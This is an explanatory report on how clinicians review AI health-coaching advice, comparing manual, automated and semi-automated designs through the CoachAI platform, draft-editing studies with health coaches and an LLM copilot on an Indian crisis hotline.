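# Clinician Review of AI Health Coaching: Manual, Automated and Semi-Automated Systems and Who Checks the Advice

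## Health coaching and the ways to divide it between people and software

Health coaching is repeated, goal-centred support for people who want to change how they eat, move, sleep or cope with stress, or who live with a chronic illness. A coach helps the person choose a goal, offers information and encouragement, and comments on progress. Markert, Sasangohar and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Telehealth Technology to Support Health Coaching for Older Adults*, distinguish coaching, which centres on the patient's behaviour, from disease management, which centres on the illness. Human coaches have usually worked face to face or by telephone. In AI health coaching, software does some or all of the work. It may read data from a phone or watch, propose goals, write messages or hold the whole conversation.

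Bad advice about food, exercise or medicines can hurt someone, so some of these systems have a clinician check what the software produces. Systems differ in what kind of clinician checks the advice, how much of it the clinician reads, and whether the patient has already seen it.

### One cycle of coaching

Coaching is a repeated cycle. The coach collects data, such as weight, meals and minutes of exercise, and interprets them. The coach and the client then set or adjust a goal, and the coach gives advice and follows up some days later to learn what the client did. The answer supplies the data for the next cycle. *Human Coaching Methodologies for Automatic Electronic Coaching (eCoaching) as Behavioral Interventions* (Chatterjee, Gerdes and colleagues, 2021) lists much the same steps for electronic coaching, and adds that the coach can be a human, an AI agent or a combination. These short cycles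 are part of a longer one. *Integrating mind-body processes and motivational interviewing in health coaching* describes the usual course, in which clients choose a goal for perhaps six months, pick small steps to take between sessions, and review their progress at the end.

Prediabetes is a convenient example because the United States has a standard coaching programme for it. People with prediabetes have blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. Their result is between 5.7% and 6.4% on the A1C test, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Half of Americans aged 65 or older have prediabetes, and only one in seven of them know it, according to CMS's *Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program Expanded Model* (2026), a booklet from the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention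 (CDC), the US public health agency, sets the programme's rules in its *Diabetes Prevention Recognition Program Standards and Operating Procedures* (2024). The programme lasts a year, with at least 16 weekly sessions in the first six months and at least one a month after that. Its simplest target outcome is losing 5% to 7% of body weight. Another is losing 4% and averaging 150 minutes of physical activity a week.

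Suppose a 58-year-old man has an A1C of 6.0% and weighs 100 kilograms. He wants to lose 5 to 7 kilograms over the year. This week he walked for 60 minutes, and his weight did not change.

| Step | Manual coaching | Automated coaching | Semi-automated coaching (one version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | He reports his weight and activity and shows the coach his food diary | A connected scale and his phone transmit weight and steps | The scale and phone transmit the data |
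| Interpret | The coach notices that he walks only at weekends | An algorithm compares the week with his target | An algorithm flags the lack of progress for a nurse |
| Set a goal | He and the coach agree on 90 minutes next week | The software raises his target to 90 minutes | The software proposes 90 minutes; the nurse, who knows about his sore knee, makes it 70 |
| Send advice | The coach suggests a walk after lunch on workdays | The software sends him a message | The nurse edits the software's message and sends it |
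| Follow up | The coach asks at the next session, and calls if he misses it | The software checks his steps daily and sends reminders | The software checks daily; the nurse calls if he falls behind |

### Manual and automated coaching

In manual coaching, a person sets the tasks, tracks progress and gives the advice. The CDC tells organisations to allow at least three to five hours of staff time for each one-hour class, because the coach also plans the session, reads food and activity records, enters data and contacts participants between classes.

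Health coaching does not necessarily require a clinician. Under the standards, coaches need 12 hours of formal training but no professional credential. Outside Medicare, the man in the example needs no referral and may report his own blood test result, so he could finish the year without a clinician looking at his case. If he develops diabetes, the programme should refer him to his primary care provider. Software that coaches without a clinician is therefore similar to much human coaching in this one respect.

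In automated coaching, software sets the tasks, tracks progress and gives the advice, and no person acts on individual cases. Markert and colleagues describe an early example by Yom-Tov and colleagues for people with diabetes. Once the patient had an activity goal, a phone app recorded movement and an algorithm chose each day's text message, without anyone entering data by hand. The algorithm used reinforcement learning, in which software takes an action, measures a reward and adjusts its next choice. The action was to send criticism, a favourable comparison with the patient's own past or with other people, or no message, and the reward was physical activity.

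Newer systems use large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI behind current chatbots, and can cover every row of the table. The system in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) turned exported Apple Health data into daily figures for sleep, heart function and activity. It then predicted stress, soreness and injury risk, talked with its seven users, all students, and could email them reminders. The interpretation step was rough, with predictions that accounted for 50% of the variation in stress, 40% in injury risk and 28% in soreness.

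Bloom, an exercise app with an LLM coach, has guardrails that make the coach refuse requests for medical advice (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). This limits what a clinician would need to check, provided the guardrails detect medical questions.

### What "semi-automated" covers

Semi-automated coaching divides tracking and advice between software and a person, who may approve, edit or replace what the software proposes. *Assistive System in Conversational Agent for Health Coaching* (Fadhil, 2019) used the same three-way division to classify CoachAI, a chatbot platform that advises physicians. In practice, the semi-automated category covers very different arrangements.

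*User Models for Personalized Physical Activity Interventions* (Ghanvatkar, Kankanhalli and Rajan, 2019) provides the best evidence of this. It is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have tried without grading the quality of each study. The review found 49 studies, published from 2013 to August 2018, of technology that personalised advice on physical activity. It classed 40 as automated and 9 as semi-automated.

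In one of the nine, software recommended activities and goals, and a medical expert could modify them. In two others, a health care expert set limits, and the software chose an activity or game level within them. In SmartLoss, a weight-loss programme, the user agreed on a goal with a nurse, and the software then sent tips whenever it predicted that the user was getting off track. Four combined conversation with automatic material. In three of these, a person telephoned the participants, who also had a website or received automatic messages. In the fourth, a coach made video calls and software supplied advice. The last of the nine combined personal advice from an expert with educational content chosen by an algorithm.

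Only the first of these arrangements clearly lets an expert see and change the software's own recommendation. Limits can rule out a dangerous training heart rate for a cardiac patient, but they cannot correct a poor choice within the permitted range. A coach who telephones once a month may never see the automatic messages sent between calls. A company can therefore call its product semi-automated, or "human plus AI", whether or not anyone checks the advice.

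The figure of 9 in 49 also doesn't show how common human coaches were, because Ghanvatkar and colleagues left out purely manual programmes. Markert and colleagues included them, and 12 of the 13 studies they reviewed of coaching with remote monitoring for older adults used a human coach. In 3 of those 12, software supplied the coach with trends, alerts or recommendations. Both reviews predate LLM coaches.

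### When a clinician can check the advice

Software can draft each message for a clinician to send, edit or discard. The clinician can catch errors before they reach the patient, but every patient has to wait for the review.

When a clinician reviews messages soon after they are sent, patients get them without waiting. The clinician reads each message within minutes or hours and sends a correction if it needs one. This works much better for advice that does harm slowly, such as a badly balanced meal plan, than for an insulin dose, which the patient may have injected before the correction arrives.

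Escalation means the software hands a case to a person when it meets some condition, such as a worrying symptom, a reading outside a set range, no progress for several weeks, or uncertainty in the model. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that some predictive models can return "I don't know" when a case is too unlike their training data. CDC permits a modest form of escalation in diabetes prevention programmes, which may use AI to flag an implausible weight. A human must then confirm the figure with the participant, and the programme must discard it if nobody can. When a dangerous case meets none of the conditions for escalation, no clinician hears of it, so the failure goes unnoticed.

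In sampling, a clinician reads a share of the conversations afterwards. This can show how often the software goes wrong and on which subjects, which helps to improve it, but it does little to protect the individual patient. If a clinician reads one conversation in twenty, chosen at random, there is only a one in twenty chance that a conversation containing bad advice will be reviewed.

In some of these arrangements, a clinician is *in the loop* and reviews every piece of advice, either before or soon after the patient sees it. In others, a clinician is *on the loop*. The software advises patients directly, while the clinician checks samples and flagged cases and can step in.

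Poursoltan and colleagues instead call the human "on the loop" whenever the software acts before staff review, however soon the review comes. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* likewise reserves "in the loop" for a professional who can change an output before anyone acts on it. A service in which a nurse reads every message ten minutes after it goes out could therefore be called "in the loop" or "on the loop", depending on the author. "Automated" can mislead too, since Poursoltan and colleagues apply it to systems that still pass some cases to staff. It is safer to ask what share of the advice a clinician reads, and whether the patient has already seen it.

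### Who the human is

"A human in the loop" can mean a physician, another licensed clinician such as a nurse, dietitian or pharmacist, or a lay coach with brief training. They differ in what they are allowed to do about an error. Suppose the software drafts a message telling the man that his A1C has risen to 6.3% and he should eat less starch and ask about medication. A physician can judge the whole message and prescribe, while a dietitian can judge the advice on starch but would normally pass the question about medication to someone else.

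A lay coach may do even less. The National Board for Health and Wellness Coaching (NBHWC), which certifies coaches in the United States, sets the limits in its *Scope of Practice* (2026). Coaches on their own do not diagnose, interpret medical data, prescribe or create meal plans, though they may help carry out a treatment plan under the licence of a qualified professional. A coach who approves the message about the man's A1C is therefore approving something the board would not let the coach write alone.

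Job titles blur the difference between health coaches and clinicians. Levine, Close and Gabbay (2020), in *A care team-based classification and population management schema for connected diabetes care*, sorted remote diabetes programmes by their staff. Programmes with physicians, nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who can adjust medication, cost the most. Programmes they called "non-physician clinician-driven", in which dietitians and diabetes educators work alongside trained health coaches, cost less. AI coaches, whose human staff seldom deal with users, cost little. Levine and colleagues proposed that health systems move patients up and down these levels as their needs and preferences change, so escalation could lead first to a coach or dietitian and only later to someone who can prescribe.

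### Reasons for keeping a clinician, and for removing one

A clinician may recognise danger that the software misses. If the man loses four kilograms in two weeks and is constantly thirsty, a programme that tracks only weight will record a success, while a nurse would suspect diabetes. Clinicians also know facts that are missing from the data, such as a new prescription or a recent fall. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 systematic review, gives the example of prostate imaging, where radiologists confirm, modify or reject the software's assessment partly because of patient information that the algorithm does not have. The review also links human involvement to accountability, since health care expects a qualified person to answer for a decision and the law in some places requires one.

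Patient trust is another reason, but the evidence here is limited. Markert and colleagues cite interviews with 12 older adults, who were mostly content to manage their health with technology, though some feared it would replace human contact.

The main arguments for removing the clinician are scarcity, cost and delay. Fadhil designed CoachAI to address physicians' workload. Software can also monitor a patient's data all night, which a human coach cannot. Medicare's prices give a rough idea of the value of live staff time. CMS pays $27 for an hour's session with a live coach and $18 for one that the participant completes alone online. Even the $18 session includes some human time, because CDC requires online programmes to offer contact with a live coach and does not count chatbots. It is less clear how much full automation would save. Markert and colleagues expected lower costs, but none of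 their 13 studies measured them.

*Balancing Innovation and Control*, a 2025 paper on the European Union's AI Act, suggests a compromise in which advice that could do more harm gets more checking. Software could then send a reminder to take a walk without review, while a clinician would check anything that amounts to diagnosis or treatment.

### Automation bias and catch rate

All the arguments for review assume that a clinician will notice what is wrong with a bad message. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it in the use of clinical software. The review suggests that LLMs may make it worse, because fluent, assured text can convey more confidence than the content deserves,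 but it found no study that tested this directly.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when the nurse knows about the sore knee but approves the 90-minute target anyway. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt, as when nobody calls the thirsty man because his case raised no flag.

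The catch rate measures how well review works. It is the share of erroneous outputs that a reviewer notices and adequately corrects. If 20 messages contain errors, and a nurse notices 12 but properly corrects only 9, the catch rate is 9 in 20, or 45%, regardless of how many error-free messages the nurse also reviewed.

A clinic cannot work out the catch rate from its records alone. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that when clinicians change little, the drafts may be good or the clinicians may not be checking them carefully. The reviewer's judgment can't simply be treated as correct, either. In a study they cite on extracting quality measures from hospital records, human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between people and AI. To measure a catch rate, someone has to know independently which outputs are wrong, either by planting errors or by having other experts judge the messages.

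The catch rate and the amount of review work together. Suppose that software sends *N* messages, that a share *e* of them contain errors, that a clinician reads a share *r* chosen at random, and that the catch rate is *c*. On average, the number of errors that nobody corrects is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*).

If 2% of 1,000 messages contain an error and clinicians catch 45% of the errors they read, a clinician who reads every message leaves 11 of the 20 errors uncorrected. A clinician who reads a random 5% of the messages leaves between 19 and 20 on average. Escalation can leave fewer errors than random sampling for the same amount of reading, but only if the messages it flags are more likely than the rest to contain errors.

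## CoachAI: a chatbot that advises the doctor instead of the patient

Ahmed Fadhil developed CoachAI at the University of Trento in Italy and published the main papers on it in 2019, before LLM coaches existed. These papers contain the clearest early account of semi-automated coaching. Most coaching software of the time recommended activities directly to patients. Fadhil wanted the recommendations to go to the physician, who would decide whether to use them. He hoped this would reduce physicians' workload and help them check whether a patient was following a plan and whether the plan suited the patient, both of which they found hard to monitor.

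Fadhil distinguishes manual, automated and semi-automated coaching by who handles "commands", the tasks set for the patient. He calls the semi-automated type "a negotiation between the previous two", so either software or a person may set and track a task.

*Conversational Agent for Health Coaching* (Jumaah, 2019), the doctoral thesis that Fadhil wrote under that surname, illustrates the aim with an invented caregiver named Sara. She has many elderly patients, sees each of them once a month, and has no time to find out whether they exercise between visits. With CoachAI, she can assign the same activities to several patients at once. The chatbot delivers the activities and asks about them afterwards, leaving her more time for the patients who need her most.

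### How the platform works

*CoachAI* (Fadhil, Schiavo and Wang, 2019) describes the full platform. Users talk to a chatbot inside Telegram, a messaging app, while the coach works from a web dashboard. A new user first answers the chatbot's questions about body mass index, exercise, diet, stress and sleep.

A classifier then labels the user's activity level as vigorous, mild or sedentary. It is a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundaries between groups. The researchers trained it on data from 375 people, with 25 features such as age, work and daily sitting time, but they give no accuracy figure.

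The coach reads the new profile on the dashboard and either writes a plan or picks a ready-made one. A scheduler sends the plan to the user at set times, and the chatbot later asks whether the user did each activity. The software averages the answers into an adherence score, so someone who reports doing five of seven activities scores 71%. Users above a fixed threshold count as highly adherent. A fitness tracker can supply some of the data automatically, but the researchers did not test this with users.

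The chatbot follows a script called a finite state machine, which moves from one step to the next only when the user's reply meets a condition. Jumaah had first tried Dialogflow, a tool for building chatbots that interpret free text, but the conversations strayed from their context. He also considered open-ended AI conversation risky in health care because its suggestions would be unpredictable. The script largely removed that risk but made the chatbot repetitive, and the researchers worried that users would lose interest.

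CoachAI's chatbot delivers plans that a person has already chosen, so a clinician has far less to check than with an LLM coach, which writes new advice in every conversation. But in a sample conversation that Fadhil prints, the chatbot overstates its role by inviting the patient to think of it as "your virtual physician".

### How the recommender chooses activities

The classifier only describes the user. A separate program, the recommender, proposes activities, on the assumption that what worked for earlier patients will suit a new patient with a similar lifestyle.

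The recommender first sorts past patients into clusters using a standard method called k-means clustering. It picks a provisional centre for each cluster, assigns every patient to the nearest centre, and then moves each centre to the average of its patients. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

When a new patient arrives, the recommender makes three comparisons:

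1. It finds the nearest cluster among patients who adhered closely to their activities, and lists what that cluster did.
2. It does the same with clusters of active, neutral and passive patients, whose adherence varied.
3. It finds the individual patients most similar to the new one, known as the nearest neighbours, and lists what they did.

It then merges the three lists and removes activities that are too similar. It judges similarity using tables that the designers built with expert help, which list activities and their properties, such as intensity. The coach receives the final list and decides whether to assign anything from it.

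Take the 58-year-old man with prediabetes, and suppose the recommender uses only two features. He sits for 9 hours a day and exercises for 1 hour a week. His distance from a cluster centre or another patient is

√[(difference in sitting hours)² + (difference in exercise hours)²].

The past patients in this example are invented.

| Compared with | Sitting (hours a day) | Exercise (hours a week) | Distance | Activities |
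|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-adherence cluster A | 8 | 2 | 1.4 | Brisk walking, swimming |
| High-adherence cluster B | 4 | 6 | 7.1 | Running |
| Active cluster | 5 | 5 | 5.7 | Running, cycling |
| Neutral cluster | 7 | 3 | 2.8 | Cycling |
| Passive cluster | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | Leisurely walking, stretching |
| Patient C | 9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Stair climbing |
| Patient D | 8 | 1 | 1.0 | Swimming |
| Patient E | 6 | 1 | 3.0 | Dancing |

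The man is closest to cluster A in the first comparison and to the passive cluster in the second. If the recommender uses two neighbours, it picks patients C and D. Swimming appears twice, and leisurely walking is very similar to brisk walking, so the merged list is brisk walking, swimming, stretching and stair climbing.

The coach knows about the man's sore knee, rules out stair climbing and brisk walking, and assigns swimming. The recommender could not have done this, because neither of its features describes his knee. More features would help, but they would need a common scale. Without one, if the designers added weight in kilograms, a difference of 20 kilograms would outweigh a difference of 2 hours. Fadhil does not specify how to scale them.

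The preference for adherent patients may also hide harm. If ten people took up stair climbing and four stopped because their knees hurt, those four would probably not be in the high-adherence clusters, so the recommender would rely mainly on data from the six who carried on.

In CoachAI, the coach reviews options before choosing a plan. Some later LLM systems, such as Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, instead write the advice themselves and hold it until a doctor approves it.

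### Fadhil's argument for a human in the loop

Fadhil, Wang and Reiterer make the fullest argument for keeping a human coach in *Assistive Conversational Agent for Health Coaching*, a journal article on the platform. They argue that chatbots have no emotions and respond poorly to users' emotions, while a person can offer support, choose the right tone and adjust a plan when the user runs into obstacles. They call the chatbot a complement to the coach and not a substitute. Jumaah adds that people who make their own plans often set unrealistic goals at first and then miss sessions, at which point a coach can make the plan easier.

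These arguments are mostly about motivation and fit. The researchers mention once that precision matters in health care but say little about catching dangerous advice, perhaps because a person was already choosing the plans.

Their evidence includes an earlier study of runners who were more engaged when a human coach designed and supervised their training remotely, and a review of cardiac rehabilitation which, they report, favoured a mixture of human and virtual coaching. Jumaah also cites a finding that people judged coaching more influential when they believed a human was providing it. This finding concerns what people believe, so it does not show that a human coach gives better advice.

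### Tests with users

Jumaah first tried a prototype for three weeks with four people over 55 with a history of heart conditions, then ran a three-week test with 15 healthy adults. The healthy adults rated the chatbot 4.5 out of 5 for ease of learning, but their ratings for usefulness (3.4) and satisfaction (3.3) were not reliably above the midpoint of 3. They liked the reminders most.

The main study lasted a month. The researchers recruited 22 people through online social networks, but three dropped out at the start. The remaining 19 were aged 19 to 53, with an average of 28.5, and most were students or recent graduates. They were sedentary and ate poorly, but all were healthy and motivated to change. The first week established their usual habits, and over the next three weeks the chatbot sent them activities for exercise, diet and stress.

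Fadhil and colleagues explain that a researcher, not a clinician, coached the participants by tracking adherence, choosing the plans and contacting participants when necessary. The activities followed general US government dietary guidance, and according to Jumaah, a health care provider had validated them against the participants' initial answers. Participants also received a weekly motivational message through a private channel for the coach.

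The user-experience results were moderately good. On a seven-point scale, participants rated ease of use, their attitude to the system and their intention to keep using it above the midpoint of 4. Ratings for usefulness and fun did not clearly exceed the midpoint. Average ratings for practicality, enjoyment, appeal and social qualities ranged from 4.7 to 5.3. Intention to keep using the system was higher in the first week than in the next two.

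Actual use also fell. In Jumaah's logs, the measure for opening activities dropped from 83% in the first week to 53% in the fourth, and the measure for giving feedback dropped from 72% to 50%. Participants said they valued the coach's private messages but seldom opened them. Jumaah suggests this was because the messages came only weekly, while the activities came daily.

The ten more adherent participants found the chatbot more useful and more fun than the nine less adherent ones did. Liking the chatbot may have helped them adhere, or doing well may have made them like it. The evidence for the difference is also weaker than the researchers report. They give p-values below 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the groups were alike, but their test statistics correspond to p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.05.

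Participants' preferences for a human or a chatbot depended on the subject:

| Subject | Human coach | Chatbot | Both | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 26% | 37% | 16% | 21% |
| Healthy diet | 58% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| Mental wellness | 26% | 5% | 58% | 11% |

The researchers conclude that people preferred a virtual coach for exercise. That was the most popular single answer, but only seven of the 19 participants (37%) chose it, and eight wanted a human, either alone or alongside the chatbot. The preference for human involvement in diet and mental wellness is much clearer. All the participants had used the same mixed system, so they were partly guessing what the alternatives would be like.

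The study found no change in participants' intentions to exercise, eat well or manage stress. In the journal article, Fadhil and colleagues rate the system "ineffective" on motivation but "highly effective" on user experience. The second rating is too generous, because their criteria require a significant improvement on most measures or a result at least as good as a comparison group's. The study had no comparison group, and scoring above the midpoint of a scale doesn't show that anything improved.

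The lack of a comparison group also weakens the researchers' conclusion that human support is "clearly more motivating". They proposed testing this in a randomised trial comparing groups with and without a human coach.

The month-long study did not test the recommender, the feature that was supposed to advise the doctor. The chatbot delivered plans that the researcher had chosen. Fadhil left connecting the recommender to the platform for future work, and the journal article still lists building an activity recommender among future improvements.

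### Did CoachAI save work or catch errors?

CoachAI was mainly meant to reduce workload, but none of the tests measured how long clinicians spent coaching with or without it. In the four-person pilot, Jumaah hypothesised that giving the chatbot more tasks would make the coach's work more efficient, but reported "little or no support" for this. The pilot was very unlikely to detect a gain in efficiency, because a researcher played the coach and the data came from the users. Jumaah acknowledges that no health coach used the tool directly, although a dietitian supervised its design and evaluation.

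CoachAI could plausibly save some time, since the chatbot did the repetitive work of sending reminders and collecting answers for 19 people for a month. But the platform also creates work, because somebody has to build plans, read the dashboard, write weekly messages and respond to alerts. Jumaah complains that earlier telemedicine systems often doubled caregivers' efforts. A fair test would time all these tasks and compare the total with the time ordinary follow-up takes for similar patients.

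The researchers did not measure error correction either. They planted no unsuitable activities, asked no independent experts to judge the plans, and don't report how many activities the health care provider changed or rejected during validation. CoachAI's catch rate is therefore unknown. Healthy and mostly young volunteers would have been a poor group for measuring it anyway, because general advice on diet and exercise is unlikely to harm them. An older patient with heart disease and several prescriptions would be a much harder test.

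### When a professional steps in

To save time, Fadhil and colleagues planned to call in health professionals only in cases of "no adherence to the plans and no interaction with the chatbot". The coach decides how long such a lapse must last. The researchers do not report how often these lapses happened in the study or how anyone responded.

The rule can catch patients who drop out. Use of the chatbot fell considerably within a month, and a patient like Sara's might otherwise go unnoticed until the next appointment. The software can apply the rule using only a record of replies. It cannot tell whether a patient is bored, busy or ill, so the coach has to find out. With a shorter waiting period, the software finds these patients sooner but raises more false alarms, which use up the time the chatbot was meant to save.

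Read literally, the rule requires both conditions, so a man who tells the chatbot every evening that he has not exercised would not trigger it. The researchers may have meant that either condition is enough, but even then the rule detects only whether the user follows the plan, not whether the plan is suitable.

| | User follows the plan | User stops following it and stops replying |
|---|---|---|
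| **Plan is suitable** | No alert, and none needed | Alert; the coach can encourage the user |
| **Plan is unsuitable** | No alert, and the harm may continue | Alert; the coach may discover the problem |

The rule gives the least protection to patients who follow their plan most closely. Suppose the coach had not known about the man's sore knee and had assigned 90 minutes of brisk walking. If the man gave up and ignored the chatbot, the coach would contact him and might learn about the knee. But if he walked through the pain, he would get a perfect adherence score and no professional would have a reason to call.

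The coach might still notice him in other ways. The chatbot is supposed to notify the coach if a user's condition deteriorates, but the researchers do not define deterioration, and the chatbot's questions about activity, diet, stress and sleep might not reveal a painful knee. The coach can also read users' feedback on the dashboard or ask about problems in the weekly message. In the study, these messages gave participants more human attention than the rule alone would have. A busy clinician who relied on the rule would have little reason to look at a patient with a perfect score.

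The recommender could then repeat the mistake with other patients. It draws some of its suggestions from highly adherent patients, and Fadhil intended it to incorporate feedback from users. The man's perfect score would place him among the highly adherent, so the recommender could suggest brisk walking to similar patients, including those with the same bad knee.

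## Software that drafts messages for human coaches to edit

In CoachAI, a person chose the activities and a chatbot delivered them. In other systems, the software drafts messages and a human coach decides what to send. How many faulty drafts reach clients depends on how coaches handle them, which researchers have measured less often than coaches' speed and satisfaction.

### How a rule-based system writes a draft

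In *Adaptive Health Coaching Technology for Tailored Interventions*, Jimison, Shapiro and Pavel (2021) tested drafts with experienced health coaches. Their platform keeps a "user model" of each client's goals, motivations, obstacles and preferences. Data from computer games, wearable devices and motion sensors in the home keep the model up to date. When new data meet a rule's condition, the software picks suitable text from a database and fills in the details.

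Each draft had four parts:

1. a greeting, picked at random, with the client's preferred name
2. feedback on how the client did on each health goal in the past week
3. recommendations for the coming week
4. a closing line, also picked at random, with the coach's name

For the 58-year-old man with prediabetes, such a draft might greet him, note that he walked for 60 of his planned 90 minutes, recommend 90 minutes of brisk walking next week and sign off warmly. Unlike an LLM, software that picks its text from a database has little room to invent facts, but it can still repeat a faulty sensor reading or recommend brisk walking to a man with a sore knee.

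The full platform also estimates how ready a client is to change. Clients who are still undecided get background information and motivation, while those who have started get messages based on how well they are keeping to the plan. The researchers left this feature out to keep the test manageable.

### Speed and quality in the 2021 test

Six coaches wrote to ten simulated patients on each of four days, producing 240 messages. The patients were all over 64, with an average age of about 80, and had some chronic illness but lived at home. On two days the coaches edited drafts, and on the other two they wrote everything themselves, with the same patient information on the screen. The researchers varied the order of the days and asked the coaches to imagine that they had 200 patients and needed to contact 40 of them each day.

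Coaches took an average of 4 minutes 59 seconds per patient without drafts and 3 minutes 14 seconds with them, or 35% less. At those averages, a day's messages to 40 patients would take about 2 hours 10 minutes with drafts instead of 3 hours 20 minutes.

Jimison and colleagues compared the quality of the messages without telling raters who had written each one or how. The coaches rated each other's messages from 0 to 10, as did seven patients who had received coaching. Neither group's ratings differed significantly between the two methods, and the patients tended to prefer the messages that had started as drafts. With only six coaches, though, the study could have missed a modest loss of quality, and the researchers did not decide in advance how large a loss would matter. The ratings also measured only how good a message seemed. The researchers planted no errors in the drafts, so how often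 the coaches would catch them is unknown.

The paper does not report how many drafts the coaches sent unchanged. One coach said that "it didn't take much time to tweak these messages", so at least one coach edited some drafts. The coaches also spent an average of more than three minutes per patient, which suggests that they weren't simply pressing "send". However, they had only ten patients a day and knew that researchers were timing them.

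### Whose words are they?

The coaches complained mainly about the drafts' tone, which they found too discouraging when a client had done little. They wanted messages to dwell on what a client had achieved and never sound negative. They also wanted more personal recommendations. They liked having a template but wanted it to be "my template", in their own words. Jimison and colleagues concluded that coaches should help write the database and perhaps be able to change it.

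The coaches thought software could certainly write the opening feedback on activity and game play, where personal tailoring mattered less to them than elsewhere in the message. This is a sensible place to save time because the feedback mostly restates data. A coach's knowledge of the client matters most in the recommendation.

A coach can also improve a message's tone but miss a problem with its advice. For example, the man's coach might change "you fell 30 minutes short" to "an hour of walking is a great start" but leave in the suggestion to walk briskly, even though his knee hurts.

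### An AI copilot on a crisis hotline

A much larger study, *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), examined an LLM "copilot" on a free crisis hotline in India, where volunteers and paid counsellors exchange WhatsApp messages with people in distress. Since March 2025, counsellors have been able to request a draft at any point in a conversation. The draft appears in a separate panel, and the counsellor can send, edit or ignore it.

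The researchers began with 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent over seven months while using the copilot. They set aside messages for which the counsellor had rejected the draft or changed it very little or not at all. This left 27,778 messages, or 29.5% of the total, that were substantially edited drafts.

The 70.5% is not an acceptance rate because it combines counsellors who thought a draft good enough to send with counsellors who thought it useless, and the paper gives no separate figure for rejected drafts. Pham and colleagues write that counsellors "frequently accepted" suggestions, but the published figures don't show how often.

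An LLM then sorted the edits into types, and the researchers checked a random sample of its work. A message could have more than one type of edit.

| Edit | Share of edited messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55% | Deleted a closing question about what the client wanted to discuss next |
| Removed empathy | 33% | Cut a remark that the client was managing a lot alone |
| Changed a question | 26% | Asked what the client had already tried, instead of what to focus on first |
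| Made it more specific | 17% | Mentioned that the client's friends had opposed a new relationship |
| Added empathy | 7% | Added "It must be so hurtful" for a client whose grandfather had died |
| Other | 4% | Explained that there was a network problem |
| Made it less specific | Under 0.1% | Dropped a detail from a question about daydreaming |

Most of these edits concern how to conduct a conversation. Some of the counsellors observed cut early questions so that clients could lead, and others complained that the copilot moved on to coping techniques too soon. Counsellors removed empathy more than four times as often as they added it, even though empathetic phrasing was the benefit they mentioned most often in a survey. The copilot may have given them useful empathetic phrases, but too many. More than a fifth of those surveyed said the copilot sounded robotic.

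In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) examined 75,777 conversations on the same hotline, all without AI assistance and nearly all from before the copilot was introduced. Clients suspected that they were talking to an AI in 1.5% of the conversations, and 21.5% of those clients said outright that they did not want one. Unanswered questions and repetitive or impersonal replies often triggered this suspicion. Repetitiveness was also the most common complaint about the copilot's drafts, so a counsellor who sent them unchanged risked losing the client's trust.

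None of the edit types covers correcting a false or dangerous statement. The first row would include both the removal of an unsafe question and the removal of an annoying one. The analysis shows how counsellors made drafts sound right, but it can't show how many harmful drafts they stopped.

### Did the copilot make counselling faster or better?

Pham and colleagues surveyed 56 counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month. Of these, 80% agreed that it made them more efficient and 79% that it reduced their stress, but the researchers did not time their work. Some counsellors found the copilot slow when speed mattered most. One volunteer said that in high-risk cases they could write a better reply themselves in the time the copilot took to produce one.

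The study also did not measure whether clients fared better. The researchers cite earlier work at the hotline in which the copilot improved counselling on 23 measures of quality, but their own evidence on quality is counsellors' opinions. Several counsellors described the copilot as a second pair of eyes. One said it had drawn attention to the absence of a client's husband, which the counsellor had overlooked and which changed their whole view of the case. A count of edits would not capture this benefit.

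About two-thirds agreed that the copilot helped them keep clients safe. When asked where it was most and least useful, 20% said it was most useful in cases of suicide and self-harm, and 14% said it was least useful in those cases.

### From crisis counselling to health coaching

A crisis counsellor may have a single live conversation with a stranger who is thinking of suicide, and has to reply within moments. A health coach usually knows the client, works towards a goal over months and can often take an hour to answer. Coaching messages also contain more facts and figures, such as blood sugar readings, portion sizes and minutes of exercise. There is therefore no reason to expect coaches to edit the same 29.5% of drafts, or to delete questions as often.

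Coaches and counsellors both seem to want drafted messages to sound like their own writing. Jimison's coaches asked for their own template, and a counsellor told Pham's team that the copilot's sentences were "still not my sentences". Both groups spent effort on style even when they approved of the content.

The hotline's method of counting edits would be riskier in coaching. Pham and colleagues compared each draft with the message sent using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the wording of two texts matches. They treated a score above 0.9 as no substantial edit. The usual version of BLEU takes the share of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that match, and multiplies these shares together before taking the fourth root. If a coach changes one word in the middle of a 40-word message, 39 of 40 words still match, along with 37 of 39 pairs, 35 of 38 triples and 33 of 37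 runs of four:

(39/40 × 37/39 × 35/38 × 33/37)^(1/4) ≈ 0.93

By this measure, a nurse who corrected "90 minutes" to "70 minutes" for the man with the sore knee, or who corrected an insulin dose, would not have edited the draft substantially. A study of coaching drafts would need to count changes to numbers, foods and medicines separately, however short they are.

### Drafts and inexperienced coaches

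Jimison's coaches agreed that drafts are especially useful to beginners, who are unsure what to say and in what tone. The hotline's survey weakly supports this. Counsellors with less than six months' experience rated the copilot 3.9 out of 5 on average for improving their skills, compared with 3.6 among the only seven respondents with more than three years' experience.

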